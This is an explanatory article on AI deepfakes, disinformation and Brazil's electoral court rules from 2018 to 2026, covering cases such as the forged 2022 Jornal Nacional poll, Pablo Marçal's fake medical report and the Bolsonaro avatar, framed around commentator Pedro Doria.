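# Pedro Doria on AI deepfakes, disinformation and Brazilian elections

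## Pedro Doria and election disinformation in Brazil before 2024

Pedro Doria is a Brazilian journalist and author who comments on technology and politics, chiefly at Meio, a digital news outlet he co-founded. Brazil votes every two years, alternating between municipal elections (2016, 2020, 2024) and general elections for president, governors and Congress (2018, 2022, 2026). In 2018, a typical piece of campaign disinformation was a real photograph with misleading text. In 2022, voters shared a forged newscast. In 2024, the country's electoral court banned campaign deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of real people saying things they never said.

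### Career and outlets

Doria worked at major newspapers before moving to digital publishing. According to Brazil Forum's *Pedro Doria*, a speaker biography, he led newsrooms at O Globo and O Estado de S. Paulo, two of Brazil's main dailies, and writes a weekly column for O Globo and for CBN, a news radio network. He studied at Stanford University and has followed the effects of digital media on journalism for more than two decades. He also writes popular history. His book closest to this subject, *Fascismo à Brasileira*, covers the integralists, Brazil's fascist movement of the 1930s, and the rise of the far right, but it relates only indirectly to election disinformation.

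In an interview with Joseph Lichterman for an online journalism course, *Module 4* (2021), Doria said the newsletter Meio launched in October 2016. He and his colleagues chose the Monday after the first round of that year's mayoral vote. Most large Brazilian cities hold a second round, so Meio's readers still had a decision ahead of them.

A search found no column, video or broadcast from before 2024 in which Doria discusses deepfakes or the falsehoods of the 2018 and 2022 campaigns. It is therefore unknown how he understood the problem then, what remedy he preferred, or whether he debated it with critics.

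### Deepfakes, edited clips and false captions

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose, with or without AI. Synthetic content is any image, sound, video or text generated or altered by AI, and much of it deceives nobody. WITNESS (2022), a human rights organisation that works with video, notes in a backgrounder that the technique used to create realistic human faces also makes fake hamburgers and cats. Deepfakes are a narrower category of audio or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known kind puts one person's face on another's body.

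WITNESS also describes how the technology worked at the time. The forger first collects images or video of the target. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces plausible imitations, and the detector classifies material as genuine or fake. The generator adjusts each time the detector identifies a fake, so over many rounds the imitations become harder to detect.

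An edited clip needs none of this, because it is a genuine recording that someone has cut, reordered or slowed down, and the speaker did utter every syllable in it. When a recording is given a false caption, the recording itself is unaltered and only the accompanying text is false.

The difference matters most to fact-checkers. They can trace the history of a photograph with a false caption. If the original of a doctored video is easy to find, comparing the two exposes the forgery fairly simply, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deepfake* (2023), an article in a Brazilian science magazine. A recording made from scratch may have no original to compare it with, so fact-checkers have to rely on flaws in the fake, and some fakes have many. In March 2022, shortly after Russia began its war against Ukraine, a video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their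 weapons and go home. His face sat on an almost motionless body, and Facebook and YouTube removed the video once the forgery became apparent.

Deepfakes have since become harder to distinguish from other synthetic content. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argued in February 2026 that generative AI now produces, without any source video, the kind of content that used to be typical of deepfakes. In their view, a legal category that depends on the method treats similar cases differently.

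### Why a court writes the campaign rules

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from its Portuguese initials) runs Brazil's elections, writes their detailed rules and judges disputes over them. It sits above 27 regional electoral courts, one for each state and one for the Federal District. Brazil has given these jobs to a specialised branch of the judiciary since 1932, while many democracies divide them between an electoral commission, a ministry and the ordinary courts. The new government of 1932 wanted to stop politicians from supervising elections because they had certified one another's victories under the previous regime.

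The Elections Law of 1997 allows the TSE to issue instructions for applying the law up to 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing with the parties. This deadline explains why the court adopted its AI rules in late February 2024 and early March 2026. The instructions may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law lacks. This limit leaves the AI rules open to continuing dispute, because the court has to justify them as applying the law's provisions on campaign advertising, though legislators in 1997 did not know of the technology.

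Congress has been slower to act. In late 2024, the Senate approved a general framework for AI that drew heavily on the European Union's AI Act, but the bill had still not become law as the 2026 campaign approached, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation*. The court's resolutions therefore remained the main rules on AI for campaigns.

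The TSE also goes into fine detail when it judges cases. In October 2022 the news outlet Brasil de Fato reported on a dispute over a campaign advertisement that called Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the former president who was running again, "corrupt" and a "thief". Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino considered the advertisement unlawful. He reasoned that everybody knew courts had convicted and jailed Lula, but everybody also knew the Supreme Court had annulled the convictions, so the two words violated the presumption of innocence. Nothing in the case was forged, and the justices had to decide how far a campaign may go in describing a real and complicated history. Deepfakes don't raise that particular problem, since whether a candidate spoke a sentence is a question of fact, but the justices still have to decide how to treat parody and who should be held responsible for sharing.

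### What circulated in 2018

The typical falsehood of the 2018 presidential race, which Jair Bolsonaro, then a far-right congressman, won with 55% of the vote, did not involve AI. The best description comes from Comprova, a fact-checking project that invited the public to forward suspicious WhatsApp messages to a tipline and gathered one of the largest known sets of such messages from any election. *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, by Burgos, describes what a single representative message would look like. It would show a real picture of electronic ballot boxes, out of context, with a claim of fraud against Bolsonaro. A short text would mix true and false misdeeds of the rival party and urge everybody to share it.

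A tipline's data is biased because it collects what people found doubtful enough to report, so it would miss falsehoods that convinced everyone who saw them. The pattern is still informative. The picture was real, some of the accusations were true, and the material cost almost nothing to make.

It is harder to say who spread the disinformation, and accounts from those years differ in emphasis. In 2018, the reporter Patrícia Campos Mello published an investigation into election disinformation on WhatsApp, which Julia Angwin of the American outlet The Markup brought up at the start of a June 2022 interview with her. In the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, Campos Mello wrote that businessmen were paying for bulk messages against Lula's Workers' Party. Diogo Rais, a scholar of electoral law, focuses on the types of accounts involved. In a chapter on fake news and deepfakes, he deals separately with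 political bots, "cyborgs" (accounts that are part human and part automated), old-fashioned fake profiles and serial activists. The activists are especially difficult to regulate because they are real citizens who share the material willingly.

How much disinformation affected the 2018 result is uncertain, because nobody can reliably separate its effect from those of other large causes. PBS's *WhatsApp skewed Brazilian election, showing social media's danger to democracy* (2018), a December opinion piece, makes a more limited claim than its title suggests. It says a coordinated campaign to discredit Bolsonaro's rivals gave him a real advantage, but it also attributes his victory to a desire for change after years of corruption scandal and to the court decision that forced Lula, the front-runner, to withdraw from the race while in jail.

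Later writers have put some of the blame on the platforms, whose algorithms favour hostile content because it holds attention. That explanation fits Facebook or YouTube better than WhatsApp, where in 2018 no algorithm chose what people saw and users spread messages by forwarding them. Forgery was not new to Brazilian politics by 2018. Souza's *Fake news política no Brasil* traces its history from 2009, when Folha de S.Paulo printed a false police file on Dilma Rousseff, the future president, on its front page, to a video from the 2022 campaign.

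### The Jornal Nacional poll of 2022

Jornal Nacional is the evening newscast of TV Globo, Brazil's largest broadcaster, and much of the country has heard opinion poll results there for decades. On 15 August 2022 it presented the first survey of the presidential race that Globo had commissioned from the pollster Ipec. Lula led Bolsonaro, the sitting president, by 44% to 32%. A different version soon spread on social media and messaging apps, in which the presenter, Renata Vasconcellos, gave Bolsonaro 44% and Lula 32%.

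Cruz made the closest study of the clip, going through it shot by shot in *A primeira deepfake eleitoral no Brasil* (2026). The clip opens on the whole studio, with its curved desk, blue background and stylised map of Brazil. The camera then moves in on Vasconcellos, who wears a dark blazer and looks straight at the viewer. The results panel is on the right of the screen. The forger changed its bars and the order of the candidates but kept the programme's colours and lettering almost exactly. The voice matches the panel. It gives Bolsonaro a range of 42 to 46 and Lula one of 30 to 34, then covers the minor candidates, the blank and spoiled votes (8%) and the undecided (7%).

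Those last figures help make the fake poll believable. With the rest, they add up to exactly 100%, and the margins of error are the usual two points either way. The forger swapped the two leaders rather than giving Bolsonaro a landslide. This left the total unchanged, so a viewer who checked the sums would have found nothing wrong.

Cruz attributes the clip's power mainly to its format. Television scholars use the term "mode of address" for the way a programme builds a relationship with its audience through language, framing and tone. A newscast addresses its viewers as citizens who are about to receive facts. Reading a poll is one of its most rigid routines, always done in the same order and the same even voice, and years of repetition have taught people to trust it. Anyone who copies the routine benefits from that trust. Cruz identifies one visible mistake in the forgery, an abrupt jump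 to a close-up of the chart where the real programme would cut smoothly, but few people watching on a phone would notice it.

The clip, Brazil's most famous electoral deepfake, may not be a deepfake in the strict sense. Cruz describes the voice as manipulated in one passage and synthesised in another, and he analysed the finished video, not the tools used to make it. The genuine bulletin contained both names and both percentages, so an editor could have come close to the false announcement by swapping pieces of the real recording. The lip movements, which Cruz found well matched, would have taken more effort. The effect on voters would have been the same whether the clip was edited this way or synthesised.

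According to Cruz's summary of press coverage at the time, the magazine Exame emphasised how hard such a fake is to detect with the naked eye. Pesquisa FAPESP considers the Jornal Nacional fakes fairly simple to verify. Both can be right, because a fact-checker can compare the clip with the original broadcast, while somebody who receives it in a family chat sees only the forgery. Cruz also cites the news site G1, which tied the video's spread to Bolsonaro's public attacks on pollsters and his unfounded doubts about the TSE. A supporter who had heard for months that the polls were rigged might have believed that this one showed the true figures.

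Cruz similarly argues that filter bubbles, echo chambers and confirmation bias explain why certain groups found the clip credible. That is plausible, but his study can't establish it because, as he acknowledges, he did not interview viewers or track how the video moved between networks. It is therefore unknown how far the clip spread or how many people believed it. It was not the only one of its kind. In *As verdades dos profundamente falsos*, Pacheco (2023) studied deepfakes of the newscast using videos and news reports he had collected from Twitter between July and October 2022. Private WhatsApp groups were not open to this kind of collection.

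The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) had prepared for 2022 mainly to deal with a different danger, false stories that damaged the image and credibility of the electoral institutions. It had set up a permanent programme to counter them, described in its *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação no Âmbito da Justiça Eleitoral*. The programme included an alert system for reporting such material. According to court figures cited by Cruz, complaints of disinformation passed on to the platforms rose by 1,671% compared with 2020. The rise is less dramatic than it looks, because 2020 was a municipal election and making reporting easier leads to more reports.

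On 20 October, ten days before the run-off between Lula and Bolsonaro, the TSE's justices voted unanimously for a measure from the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, to speed up and toughen action against disinformation in the final stretch. Brasil de Fato reported that it included a ban on paid campaign advertising online. The measure applied to all kinds of falsehood. The TSE did not write rules specifically for AI until February 2024, in Resolution 23.732.

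## The 2024 deepfake ban and the municipal elections

A search found no column, newsletter or video from 2024 in which Doria discusses the TSE's AI rules, the municipal campaign or its most notorious forgery. It is therefore unknown whether he thought the ban could work or whether the elections went as he expected.

The justices adopted the rules on 27 February 2024, about seven months before Brazilians elected mayors and councillors in more than 5,500 municipalities. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) amends the court's 2019 resolution on campaign advertising and puts most of the provisions on AI in new articles 9-B to 9-E. Campaigns must label most synthetic content and may not use deepfakes, even labelled ones.

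### Labels and bans

Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for an advertisement to label it when a campaign uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The label must make clear that the content is fabricated or manipulated and name the technology used. An audio advertisement needs the notice at the start. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in the audio description for blind people, and a video needs all three. A leaflet needs a notice on every page that contains AI material.

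Campaigns don't have to label routine production work. This includes cleaning up sound and pictures, designing logos and title sequences, and pasting a candidate and supporters into what looks like a single photograph. The exemption for photographs is generous, since a composite can suggest a meeting that never took place, but the justices treated such composites as customary campaign marketing.

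Article 9-C contains two bans. One covers fabricated or manipulated content, whether or not it was made with AI. It applies only if the content spreads plainly false claims or facts taken out of context, and could harm the balance of the race or the integrity of the election.

The deepfake ban prohibits synthetic audio or video that has been digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidacy. It applies whether the person is living, dead or fictitious, and even if they consented. This definition is wider than the everyday one because it doesn't require that anyone be deceived, but it excludes still images.

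Suppose a candidate for mayor releases a video promising a new hospital. An AI-generated tour of the finished building is legal if the video carries the label. If she has lost her voice and her team clones it to read the script, the video breaks the deepfake ban, even if she agreed, wrote the script herself and disclosed the cloning in a label. An AI-generated scene of her opponent promising to close the hospital also breaks the ban. Lawyers could argue over whether cutting the "not" from a real recording of him saying "I will not close the hospital" creates synthetic content, but the edit would break the falsehood ban if it could affect the race.

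The team might also want to use a fictitious AI-generated presenter, but the rules on this are hard to reconcile. The deepfake ban covers fictitious people, which suggests that such a presenter is illegal, yet article 9-B lets campaigns communicate with voters through labelled avatars and chatbots as long as these don't simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A labelled chatbot could therefore answer questions about the hospital but could not pose as the candidate. The complaint by Coura and colleagues about inconsistent treatment applies here too.

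Real campaigns soon produced borderline material. Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, shared an AI-manipulated video of himself dancing to his campaign song in various places. The video appears at the top of *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation. Read literally, the definition covers the clip, because it is synthetic video that alters a living person's image to favour a candidacy, but the clip seems unlikely to have misled anyone about anything important.

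### Penalties and platform duties

A missing label leads to immediate removal of the content, by the platform or on a judge's order. The penalties for breaking article 9-C are much heavier. Under the resolution, a breach counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and candidates lose their registration or, if they have already won, their office. A breach can also lead to a criminal inquiry, and a judge can impose a fine even after the content has been removed.

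The classification as abuse matters because the TSE may not create new penalties. Electoral law already punished abuse of power and misuse of the media with removal, so the justices applied an existing penalty to new conduct. However, they set no minimum level of seriousness. Read literally, the article would remove a mayor from office over a dancing video. According to *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections*, a November 2024 report by the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, courts favoured a restrictive interpretation, which is understandable when the alternative is to overturn an election.

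Platforms have duties that don't depend on a court order. They must take steps to reduce the circulation of plainly untrue or seriously out-of-context claims that could damage the integrity of the election, including by running complaint channels and adjusting their recommendation systems. They may not sell promotion for such claims. If a user reports one, they must act at once to stop it from spreading and earning money, and a judge can order them to promote a correction free of charge to an audience of the same size. In election years, they must also assess how their services affect the vote, including the risk of political violence against women.

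Article 9-E also makes platforms jointly liable if they fail to remove certain material immediately during the election period. This material includes attacks on democracy, hate speech, threats against electoral officials, falsehoods about voting or counting, and AI-made content without the required label. The rule on unlabelled AI content is the hardest to comply with, because a platform has to recognise that content is synthetic before it can tell that a label is missing. A cautious company might remove genuine recordings as a result.

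The resolution also deals with falsehoods that reappear from town to town. The TSE puts its removal decisions in a public repository, and local judges must follow them in cases involving substantially similar content, even if somebody has edited it to evade automatic detection. This rule covers falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process and the electoral courts, but not about candidates, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about similar deepfakes of two mayoral candidates.

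### The free-speech objection

An anonymous X user objected to the resolution almost immediately, in a note that was on the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checking system by 29 February 2024 and is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). The user called the rules extremely prohibitive and argued that the problem is how people use the technology, not the technology itself. The user also accused the court of once again obstructing the debate in Congress and warned of a threat to free expression.

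The wording of the deepfake ban supports the anonymous note's complaint about technology, though the note itself has no authority. The falsehood ban targets a harmful use, since a judge has to find that the content is untrue and could cause damage, but the deepfake ban requires neither finding. A parody song in a mayor's cloned voice may deceive nobody and still fit the definition if it aims to hurt his candidacy. Its maker's best defence would be that a citizen's joke isn't campaign advertising, which judges would have to decide case by case.

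The closest thing to a reply from the courts is a set of training slides by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, which exclude opinion, art, religious content and unverifiable claims from the ban on disinformation. This is a good answer to concerns about falsehood, because an opinion or a joke is not a false statement of fact. It helps the maker of the parody song less, because the definition of a deepfake doesn't mention falsity.

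A better argument for so blunt a rule is that courts can apply it quickly. A judge with two days left before a vote can establish whether a voice is synthetic more easily than whether a joke is fair or a claim misleading. There is a similar argument for banning clones even when the person consents. If candidates could authorise clones of themselves, voters would get used to hearing them and would find it harder to recognise an unauthorised one. But the rule also bans harmless uses, such as a candidate who has lost her voice using a clone of it.

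The court has a stronger defence against the charge of obstructing Congress. The resolution's preamble cites article 57-J of the Elections Law, in which Congress instructed the TSE in 2017 to regulate online campaigning in light of the technology available at each election. That instruction plainly supports a labelling rule, but it less obviously supports the loss of office for any deepfake, however trivial. Franco and Fatel, in *Inteligência Artificial e Eleições Municipais*, ask whether the TSE's rules obstruct free expression or protect democracy. The rules can do both. Adding a label takes a speaker a few seconds, while the deepfake ban prohibits a whole form of expression.

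### How much AI the campaigns used

In July 2024, before the vote, the Catholic research institute IHU (2024) published a warning from a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo about "superpersuasion" and synthetic images and voices almost faithful to the originals. She thought the useful distinction was now between synthetic and non-synthetic rather than real and unreal, which is roughly the distinction that article 9-B requires campaigns to mark.

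The campaign was more ordinary than that. DFRLab monitored it for six months. According to IVADO (2025), a Canadian AI research consortium, the lab found at least 75 cases in which local politicians or their supporters, despite the ban, used AI to make images, audio or video that promoted a candidacy or damaged a rival. The count is a minimum because nobody can monitor private WhatsApp groups in thousands of towns. But it also includes promotional material that harmed no one, and it is small for a country with more than 5,500 mayoral races.

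Similarly, only four of 83 checks from the campaign period by the fact-checking agencies Lupa and Aos Fatos involved deepfakes. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, says in a guide for journalists covering the 2026 election that disinformation in 2024 was mostly of the traditional kind. So fears of an AI-driven election largely did not come true, at least in the material researchers could see.

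All these counts are limited by where researchers look. Santano (2025), in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, monitored short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October 2024, the day after the run-off, to check how much campaigns used AI and to what effect. Short video was a sensible choice. NEV-USP's *Monitoramento das Eleições Municipais de 2024* (2024), a report by a University of São Paulo research centre, calls the vote "the election of the Reels", after Instagram's clips of 15 to 90 seconds. But TikTok is public, and much of the false material of 2018 had spread through private messages.

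Campaigns can also use AI without leaving a visible trace. Data Privacy Brasil warns against concluding that campaigns did not use AI, because people can combine it with other tools at any stage of producing and circulating information. A campaign worker could ask a chatbot for twenty versions of a false rumour and forward them as plain text, and a count of deepfakes would not include them.

The low numbers don't show that the ban was unnecessary either. Candidates could lose office for using deepfakes, so they had a strong reason to avoid them. The ban may have deterred local campaigns, or the technology may have been less useful to them than people had feared. Every town voted under the same rules, so there are no unregulated campaigns to compare them with.

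### Women candidates and the court cases

The DFRLab also found five women candidates who were victims of deepfake pornography. These cases are a small part of the count, but they differ from deepfakes meant to deceive voters. A fake nude humiliates its target even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so labeling it would not undo the harm. IVADO notes that such attacks often discourage women from taking public office. If so, some of the damage comes in later elections, when women who would have run decide not to.

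The resolution suits these cases poorly. The deepfake ban covers only audio and video, and a fake nude may be a still image. The victim can turn to the falsehood ban, but she must show that the picture spreads an untrue fact and could affect the race, even though her complaint is about a sexual attack.

Two studies have examined how the regional electoral courts handled deepfakes. Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024), in *Construindo Consensos*, reviewed the courts' decisions for IDP, a law school and research institute in Brasília, and included a separate part on "deep nudes". Azevedo, in a University of Brasília dissertation, analysed 101 appeal rulings from the 2024 elections. She examined whom the material targeted, which parties were involved, what it showed and the judges' grounds for finding, or declining to find, a deepfake. She then related the content to political violence against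 women, which in her view is years old and has taken a new form through the technology.

A sample of rulings is good evidence of how judges reason, but it can't reliably show how common deepfakes are. It leaves out every case that ended with a local judge and every victim who kept quiet to avoid drawing more attention to the images. It may also include complaints about material that turned out not to be a deepfake. Azevedo's 101 rulings therefore don't correct the DFRLab's lower count of 75 uses of AI, because the two figures measure different things.

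### The Marçal forgery

The most notorious falsehood of the campaign was a medical report about Guilherme Boulos, a left-wing congressman running for mayor of São Paulo. Pablo Marçal, a businessman and self-help coach running against him for a small party, the PRTB, posted it two days before the first round. In the report, a doctor supposedly described treating Boulos for a psychotic episode brought on by cocaine.

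The document was a crude forgery. The political news site Congresso em Foco reported that federal police examiners found the identity number was not Boulos's, the clinic's name was wrong and the doctor's signature was false. The doctor was already dead, according to *Marçal não manda nos seus eleitores*, a commentary in the magazine Crusoé. Marçal told the police that he had received the document from his team, and he denied forging it.

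The report contained no synthetic voice or moving image, so it was not a deepfake under article 9-C. The resolution still covered it, because the falsehood ban applies to fabricated content whatever the method, and article 10 forbids using technological tools to fabricate images that spread false facts about a candidate. But Boulos lacked time, because the polls were about to open.

On the available evidence, older methods did more harm than AI in 2024, judged by reach and seriousness. The forged report came from a leading candidate in Brazil's largest city and concerned a crime that voters might well consider disqualifying. No AI case in the published counts was as prominent. The report's effect on votes is unclear. It may have taken votes from Boulos or driven away potential Marçal supporters. According to NEV-USP, Marçal finished third, about 56,000 votes behind Boulos, who lost the run-off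 to the sitting mayor, Ricardo Nunes. Crusoé gives a reason to doubt that politicians can steer voters so precisely. After Tabata Amaral, another defeated candidate, endorsed Boulos for the run-off, a Datafolha poll found that only half of her voters supported him and a third preferred Nunes.

The response reopened the argument about the courts. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice who by then no longer presided over the TSE, ordered Marçal to testify to the federal police within 24 hours. He wrote that Marçal had used subterfuge to reach X, which was then blocked in Brazil on Moraes's orders, and had spread disinformation there. Crusoé's *O laudo falso de Marçal, o atropelo de Moraes* objected that Moraes had intruded on the electoral courts' jurisdiction, and that critics were wrong to blame social networks for what one candidate had chosen to publish. The second point has some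 force, since Marçal also linked Boulos to cocaine in televised debates, where no algorithm was involved.

On 8 November 2024, twelve days after the run-off, the police formally accused Marçal of producing and using the false document, according to Cavalcante's *PF indicia Pablo Marçal por falsificação de laudo* (2024). The civil case took until February 2026, when a São Paulo court ordered him to pay Boulos R$100,000 for the series of false statements about cocaine, according to Correio da Manhã's *Marçal é condenado a R$ 100 mil de indenização a Boulos* (2026). Marçal said he would appeal. Boulos, by then a government minister, said the sum was too low and that he would pursue the criminal case (Yamamoto, 2026).

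## The 2026 rules and the national election

A search of Meio's programme listings up to July 2026 found no comment by Doria on AI in the national vote, though he may have written about it in his O Globo column. The search did find a forecast about party politics. Doria (2026) titled the 27 April episode of *Ponto de Partida*, his political commentary for Meio, "Essa Eleição Vai Ser um Inferno" ("This election is going to be hell"). He argued that Lula's Workers' Party (PT) wanted the votes of the political centre but had just published a manifesto that blamed liberals for the country's problems. The right was promising an amnesty for people who had attempted a coup, and no liberal was running. He also said the manifesto was factually wrong, citing World Bank and UN food agency figures. This is the only falsehood he is known to have attacked before the campaign, and it appeared in a signed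 party document that did not require AI to write.

Three days earlier he had answered viewers' questions about free expression. The federal government's legal office had acted, at the request of congresswoman Erika Hilton, against politicians, comedians and journalists who criticised a bill on misogyny. Meio's summary of the episode calls this an attempt to silence them. Doria may well distrust official control of political speech, but a dispute over criticism of a bill is weak evidence of what he would do about a cloned voice.

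Doria discussed AI in July on the technology programme he presents with the journalist Cora Rónai. The listings for Canal Meio's *Pedro + Cora* (2026) show an episode on 7 July about the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's optimism, one on 9 July about AI tools displacing Google's search engine, and one on 14 July about ChatGPT's increasingly human speech, including its Brazilian accents. Synthetic voices and question-answering chatbots both mattered to the election, but the summaries don't connect either to it. All these episodes came out before the official campaign opened on 16 August. Nothing by him on the subject turned up from the campaign or the weeks after it.

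### What Resolution 23.755 added

The TSE's justices approved the new rules on 2 March 2026, three days before the legal deadline. Resolution 23.755 updated the 2024 rules and left the deepfake ban in place. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that the justices voted unanimously to add a ban on modified content involving candidates' images or voices on social media in the 72 hours before the election and the 24 hours after it.

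Deepfakes were illegal throughout the campaign, so the blackout matters mainly for material that would otherwise be lawful, such as a labelled AI-generated picture of a candidate. The deepfake ban covers only audio and video, so a campaign could presumably post such a picture in September but not on 2 October, two days before the first round.

The justice who steered the rules through the court defended them that May in an article for Correio da Manhã (2026). The justice wrote that fighting disinformation requires more than removing content after the damage, and that a democracy needs protection from fraud as well as free expression. The argument is strongest in the last days of a campaign, when a false recording can reach voters faster than a judge can rule on it. Pablo Marçal's forged medical report appeared in the last days of the 2024 campaign, though a blackout on AI-modified content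 depicting candidates would not have covered it.

### Chatbots and the question of whom to vote for

Resolution 23.755 also applies when nobody publishes anything, such as when a voter asks a chatbot to choose a candidate. According to ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), the resolution prohibits generative AI tools from recommending candidates or influencing the voter's choice, directly or indirectly. The tools may not rank, suggest or prioritise candidacies, give opinions on them, or favour or disfavour anyone in any other way.

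Taken literally, that covers a great deal. If a voter asks which candidate has promised to cut taxes, an accurate answer names some candidates and leaves out others, which could easily influence someone who cares about tax. Even a neutral list has to put somebody first. A company that wants to be safe will make its chatbot refuse such questions, and voters will lose a convenient way to compare programmes.

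ITS Rio warns in its guide for journalists that developers train most AI models mainly on English text, so the models' information about Brazilian elections is weak, especially at the local level. Models can also reproduce biases about gender, race, class and region. Their training data ends at a fixed date, so a model whose data stops in 2025 has no record of who registered as a candidate in August 2026. Unless it searches the web, it might recommend somebody who isn't running.

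The institute's own tests are named after *boca de urna*, the Brazilian term for exit polls and also for illegal canvassing at polling stations. Researchers asked several AI systems questions such as "which candidate is best" and "who should I vote for", and examined which official and news sources the systems relied on. ITS Rio ran the tests in March 2026, before the resolution took effect, and again in May, about two months after it did.

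Comparing the two rounds is a sensible way to look for an effect, but companies also update their models every few months for reasons unrelated to Brazilian law, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same afternoon. If a system recommended a candidate in March and refused in May, the cause might be the rule or an ordinary update. A recommendation in May is easier to interpret, because it would look like a breach whatever had changed since March.

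Tests of this kind matter more for chatbots than for deepfakes. A rival can report a fake video that is posted publicly, but a chatbot's advice appears in a private conversation, and the voter who receives it has little reason to complain, so somebody has to ask the questions on purpose. Federal prosecutors have taken an interest, and the May report is in the file of a proceeding they numbered in 2025.

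### The Bolsonaro avatar

The most prominent case under the deepfake ban arose before the campaign had officially begun. At its convention on 25 July, the Liberal Party (PL) nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president and showed an AI-made video in which an avatar of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsed him. The Supreme Court had convicted Jair Bolsonaro in 2025 over an attempted coup.

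The video looks like a clear breach under the 2024 definition. It was synthetic, reproduced a living person's image and was meant to favour a candidacy. Bolsonaro's permission would not have made it legal, because the ban applies even when the person consents, and a label would not have made it legal either. The PL's lawyers could still have argued that a party convention in July is not campaign advertising, which the law allows only from 16 August, although Flávio also released the video to the public.

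The Correio da Manhã column *Cuidado! Um robô pode decidir o seu voto nas eleições deste ano* (2026) pointed to a larger problem with allowing the appearance. It reported that the PL was already preparing more in case the court approved the first. Other parties could then do the same. The PSD might show Juscelino Kubitschek, the president who built Brasília, backing its candidate Ronaldo Caiado. The PT might have Getúlio Vargas, who died in 1954, call on workers to re-elect Lula. Neither man can give permission, and although their heirs might sign a licence, they would only be guessing what each man would have thought of a politician he never met. The existing rule avoids this problem because it applies regardless of consent.

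The case for an exception is stronger for a living person. If Bolsonaro did approve the script, voters correctly learned that he supported his son, whereas a video made without his consent would have misled them. The 2024 rule treats both cases alike. But an exception for consent would require judges to establish, during a campaign, who had agreed to what and whether the agreement covered later edits of the clip. Viewers would find this even harder. According to *Inteligência Artificial domina a campanha e representa risco para a eleição* (Júnior, 2026), the communications laboratory Projeto Brief found that fewer than half the participants in a survey could identify a video as AI-made. The result probably depends a lot on which video people saw, but it weakens the argument that everyone would recognise an avatar as AI-made.

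Júnior reported on 15 August that the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had signalled a loosening of the total ban on deepfakes, whether they helped or harmed a candidate. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques to the Supreme Court in 2020. That week the court postponed a meeting on the subject, and the case was still awaiting judgment. Days earlier, Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026) had listed the fight against deepfakes among the court's priorities. A search found no report of a final ruling on the avatar.

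So parties entered the official campaign on 16 August without knowing whether an authorised avatar was a legitimate advertisement or grounds for losing their registration. That uncertainty favoured campaigns willing to take risks over those that followed the written rules. A political scientist interviewed for Brasil de Fato's *Uso de IA por Flávio Bolsonaro antecipa dilemas da Justiça Eleitoral* (2026) had expected the episode to preview the court's dilemmas in this election.

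An order over an AI-made football video from Lindbergh Farias, a PT congressman, involved a simpler problem, the lack of an AI label. Under the 2024 rules, a missing label is enough for removal, and a judge need not decide whether anyone was deceived or had given permission. A politician can usually fix this by adding the label, provided the video isn't also a deepfake, but a label would not have made the PL's avatar lawful.

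### False endorsements and hired faces

The party presented the avatar's endorsement as authorised, but unauthorised endorsements were more typical of the campaign. According to *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), an article by the Mexican fact-checking outlet Verificado, the most frequent use of AI was to make deepfakes that simulated support for a candidate. Some had millions of views, which strengthens the case against authorised clones, because they can make such fakes easier to believe.

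Other material had no real person in it. La República's *Los influencers que moldean la elección de Brasil ahora son creados por* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg story, reported that by late August researchers at the Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project that monitors AI in the election, had identified 18 AI-generated avatars taking part in online political debate. Though 18 is a small number, each avatar can post all day and may have a large audience. The 2024 rules' ambiguity about fictitious presenters also affects these avatars.

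Some operators of fake political profiles wanted money and did not care who won. *Mulheres de IA na política* (Toledo, 2026), a BBC News Brasil investigation, described a network of fake profiles of AI-generated women who appealed to supporters of Lula or of the Bolsonaros. The operators used men's political loyalties to attract them, then sold them intimate videos in closed channels abroad. This exposes a gap in the TSE's approach, because the most serious penalty in its rules is the loss of a candidacy or an office, and swindlers have neither. Only the platforms can do much about such accounts, and they would first have to recognise that the women are synthetic.

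Shortly before the run-off, El Día's *La inteligencia artificial invade la campaña en Brasil y genera alertas* (2026) described fake videos, invented polls and candidates turned into superheroes. The invented polls resemble the forged Jornal Nacional bulletin of 2022. Nobody mistakes the superhero portrayals for reality, but a count of AI content may include them along with the polls.

### What the counts measure

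In a February report, published before the campaign, the fact-checking agency Lupa found that false content made with AI had risen by 308% in Brazil from 2024 to 2025. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) understates the increase in its headline, since a rise of 308% means slightly more than four times as much. Brazil voted in 2024 and not in 2025, so an election can't explain the increase. Cheaper and better tools probably explain part of it. Fact-checkers may also have looked harder for AI content as AI became a bigger public issue, which would raise the count even if the amount in circulation had stayed the same.

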